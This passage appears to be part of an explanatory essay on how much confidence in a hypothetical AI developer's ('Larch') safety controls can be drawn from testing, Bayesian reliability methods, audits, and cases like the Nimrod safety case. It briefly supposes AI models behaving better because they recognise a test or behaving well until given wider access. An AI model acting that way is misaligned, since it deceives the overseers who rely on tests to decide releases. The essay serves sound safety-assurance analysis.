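Nobody is that ignorant about a real system, so Littlewood and Strigini examined the other evidence that engineers rely on, including the record of the team that built the system. If a method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and the observer had no earlier view of it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even if somebody could establish that all 18 of Larch's recent versions were safe, the expected chance that the next one is safe would be only 19 in 20.

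Finding and fixing faults also helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A study of large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Larch's engineers would probably see the same pattern with jailbreaks, because the ones they patch this month are mostly the ones that were easy to find. A patch can also introduce a new flaw.

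The two researchers concluded that combining a good process with clean tests gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. An observer can believe that a system is extremely reliable after a short test only if they already believed something close to that before it.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long, on average, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would have to be tested before it failed once. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years.

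They also showed why adding safeguards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three programs do the same job, and each fails about once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But a year of testing without a joint failure shows only that joint failures happen less than about once in 10,000 hours, so nobody could confirm that the programs fail independently, as the calculation assumes. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

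These papers don't set a fixed limit on what anyone can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that readers thought they had set one. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. Such tests still leave doubts about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. An AI company can run millions of simulated attacks overnight, but the assessor still has to ask whether real attackers would behave like that, and whether the model behaved better because it recognised a test.

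A developer can also design its system so that it needs less confidence in the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed them to add separate safety mechanisms. Larch could separate Larch 4 from outside networks with a simple barrier that doesn't rely on any AI model. An assessor can test such a barrier far more thoroughly than a model's intentions.

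### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine an assessor's beliefs before a test with the test's results. It normally requires a full prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people have such detailed beliefs, and any details they invent can determine the answer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only what she can defend, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

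Suppose Larch's assessor has studied the design of the controls and is 90 percent confident that the yearly chance of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000. She wants to know how sure she can be that it is no higher than one in 1,000 after *n* clean years. In the least favourable case, if she is right, the chance is exactly one in 10,000. If she is wrong, it is only just above one in 1,000, where clean years would do least to expose her mistake. Her confidence is then

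0.9 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.9 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.1 × 0.999^*n*)

After ten clean years, her confidence has risen from 90 percent to 90.1 percent. She would need about 830 clean years to reach 95 percent. That is far fewer than the 3,000 or so that experience alone would require, but still too many to help a company that has to decide about a release next month. Her 95 percent is the probability that the claim is true, while 95 percent confidence from experience alone means that a system riskier than one in 1,000 would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record.

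A cautious assessment also requires many more tests, even when a company can repeat them quickly. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many tests without a failure would justify giving software a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would need 4,602. With the conservative method, she would need between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which part of that initial belief she was willing to state.

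After a single failure, the conservative answer can be zero however many successes follow, if the assessor's earlier evidence doesn't rule out that the software almost always fails. Salako and Muhammad defend this result because the method can use only what the assessor is prepared to claim.

The weak point for AI is the 90 percent that Larch's assessor started with. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a figure on the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use. Frontier AI has no such history. The usual calculation also assumes that every trial is independent and has the same chance of failure, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from this can change the answer significantly. Trials against an attacker who learns from each attempt are far from meeting that assumption.

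Evidence about an old version adds only a little to confidence in a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving system that moves to an easier setting and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84.4 to about 89.9 percent, and adding more has almost no effect. Moving from Larch 3 to the more capable Larch 4 is a move towards a harder setting, so Larch 3's record should count for even less.

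A company can still use these methods to decide how fast to expand. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes restricting a new system's early use to keep the risk acceptable, then extending it as safe operation accumulates. At Larch, 20 engineers might use Larch 4 on an isolated network for a month before anyone else gets access. The assessor then has to defend a claim about only the next month, which is much easier than defending one about the model's whole life. The approach works best if early failures are small and visible. It gives less protection if a thief needs only one chance to copy the weights, or if a model behaves well until it has wider access.

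### What a clean opinion is worth

Like other tests, an assessor's opinion has error rates. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers have a serious deficiency in their controls, and audits catch 60 percent of those 300 and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 700.

The auditors give clean opinions to 120 companies with a grave deficiency and 665 without one, so a company with a clean opinion has about a 15 percent chance (120 in 785) of having a grave deficiency. If audits caught 90 percent of the deficient companies, the chance would be about 4 percent. The value of a clean opinion also depends heavily on how common grave deficiencies were before the audit.

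| Companies with a grave deficiency before the audit | Chance after a clean opinion, if audits catch 60% | Chance after a clean opinion, if audits catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 39% | 14% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for a young industry with few agreed standards. In that case, a director who reads a clean opinion from a mediocre audit should still think a grave deficiency is quite likely.

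An adverse opinion is much stronger evidence. In the original example, auditors flag 180 deficient companies and 35 sound ones, so about 84 percent of adverse opinions are correct.

A second audit helps if the second assessor doesn't tend to miss the same things as the first. Two clean opinions would cut the 15 percent chance of a grave deficiency to about 7 percent if the assessors' errors were independent, but would barely change it if both used the same tests. If a company could drop an assessor who was about to report a grave deficiency, hire another and publish only a clean result, the chance would rise to about 22 percent. A board should therefore ask whether any other assessor started the work and didn't finish it.

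Nobody has measured how often audits of frontier developers catch a serious deficiency. Larch's committee chair could test the assessor by having a small team plant ten realistic faults in a copy of the company's systems and records, then counting how many the assessor finds. Ten faults would give only a rough estimate, because an assessor who finds six could have a true detection rate from about 26 to 88 percent. Several companies could pool their results to narrow the range. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, insurers and others to fund and publish independent studies of audit quality.

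### What inspections of financial audits measure

Financial auditing has had detailed standards and regular inspections for decades, so its deficiency rate is a useful check on optimism about AI assurance. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 percent the year before. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent.

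A serious deficiency here means that the auditor signed the opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been accurate. The figures aren't representative of audits in general, because inspectors choose many of the files for their risk or difficulty. They also don't measure how many false accounts auditors miss, so they can't be used directly in the calculation above.

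Inspections of financial audits show that qualified accountants who work under clear rules, and know that an inspector may read their files, still quite often sign before they have done enough. Suppose AI audits caught 90 percent of grave deficiencies when assessors did the work properly, but one audit in five was so thin that it caught nothing. Overall detection would fall to 72 percent. If the chance of a grave deficiency was 30 percent before the audit, the chance after a clean opinion would be about 11 percent instead of 4. The assumption that a poor audit catches nothing is deliberately harsh, since it usually catches something. But AI assessors have weaker standards to follow and no inspectorate, so it would be surprising if they did better than accountants.

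### Whether to state confidence as a number

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to ask the assessor for one overall figure, such as "87 percent confident that Larch's controls are adequate". People may want such a figure because so much depends on error rates.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to put numbers on confidence in an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help with a cyberattack. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and looking for reasons they might be wrong. They found the numbers hard to produce, but trying to produce them could improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts in a Delphi exercise, in which panellists give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise.

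A panel of models could make the process more consistent and its reasoning easier to inspect. But it can't show that the answer is right, because models with similar training may make the same mistake. Larch's assessor would at least have to compare the panel's estimates with those of people who know the systems.

The best-known critics of calculating confidence in safety arguments are Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, who reviewed the main proposals in 2017. They found that supporters usually illustrated a method with an example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom tested it through experiments or historical cases. They also showed that the methods could give implausible answers, and wanted much better validation before anyone used such a calculation to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

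Calculating confidence in a claim from smaller claims could give a misleading result. Suppose the assessor is 95 percent confident in a claim about Larch's incident response. A colleague splits it into ten smaller claims, gives each 95 percent and multiplies them. Confidence drops to about 60 percent, although nothing about the company has changed. If he averaged them instead, he could raise the result by adding claims that are easy to support.

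Defenders of numerical estimates answer that describing uncertainty in words doesn't remove it. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (2021), Strigini disagrees with engineers who say that companies should stop making up numbers and invest in good design and checking. He and Littlewood had argued in their 2011 article that a dispute over which safety practices are better is about how often approved systems will fail, so it needs probabilities. They also thought the calculation would be useful if it revealed few grounds for confidence.

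Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, partly meet the critics' objection by asking assessors to check that the argument is logically sound before they attach any probabilities. This guards against a high score for a bad argument, but assessors still need a basis for the probabilities. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that expert judgement will probably always play an important part.

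An assessor should say how unsure she is, as the defenders argue, but the critics are right about single overall scores. Larch's report should give measured rates as numbers, with the sample size beside them. For judgements, the assessor could give a range, her reasons and the assumption that would change the range most if it were wrong. For example, she might put the chance that the capability tests missed a dangerous ability at 15 to 40 percent, mainly because the testers had only three weeks.

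She can also earn some trust in her numbers by forecasting results the board can soon check. For example, before each new test of the monitor, she could write down how likely she thinks it is to pass. If she gives it an 80 percent chance in 20 tests, it should pass about 16 of them. Directors would learn how reliable her probabilities are for these tests, though this would not prove that she is right about catastrophes.

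### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

In the 2009 Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the main dangers. He concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

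BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case open and another 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. They used the safety case to document this belief and did not look hard for evidence against it.

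An AI company could repeat most of these mistakes. Its managers might point to several years without a catastrophe, hire a respected outside reviewer who has too little time, and give the board a long document that lists unfinished work near the end. Haddon-Cave wanted the military to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand. A document that opens with the largest unresolved risks would be harder to mistake for proof of safety, though the new name alone wouldn't make anyone examine the risks more carefully.

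### Whether weak assurance is worse than none

Some critics argue that a weak audit is worse than no audit because it makes people careless. The Nimrod case gives this argument some support but can't prove it, because without a safety case the Ministry might still have kept flying the same aircraft, relying on the same 30-year record.

The reassurance an audit gives can do more harm than the audit does good, depending on how people respond to it. Suppose that, of the 1,000 developers, every one that receives an adverse opinion repairs its controls, so the number with a grave deficiency falls from 300 to 120. If nobody changes how they use their models, even this mediocre audit removes more than half of the problem. But if companies with clean opinions respond by putting their models to three times as many dangerous uses, the remaining 120 create as much exposure as 360 did before, which is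 worse than having no audit. The break-even point is two and a half times as many uses, or ten times if audits catch 90 percent of deficiencies.

Evidence from other fields suggests that scrutiny can improve conduct, as it did among Gujarat's polluting plants. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar workplaces they hadn't. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. In Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects, which usually had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. When villages knew that an audit was certain, missing spending fell by about eight percentage points.

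These are good experiments, but they tested scrutiny backed by authority and measured harms that happen often enough to be counted. They don't show that a brief voluntary review would make an AI company safer.

Insurers also check on companies from outside, but their record is more mixed. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes some insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. Insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighs that effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. He doesn't claim that insurance always helps.

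The claim that weak assurance is worse than none seems too strong, because a weak audit that finds a real fault is still useful. The danger comes from clean opinions, and a board can limit it by requiring more assurance before acting on a clean opinion than on an adverse finding. Larch's committee could restrict a model's use at once after any credible adverse finding, but refuse to widen its use on the basis of a clean opinion with only limited assurance. This policy would sometimes hold back a safe model for a few weeks, but it would also give managers a reason to pay for a more thorough audit when they want to expand a model's use.
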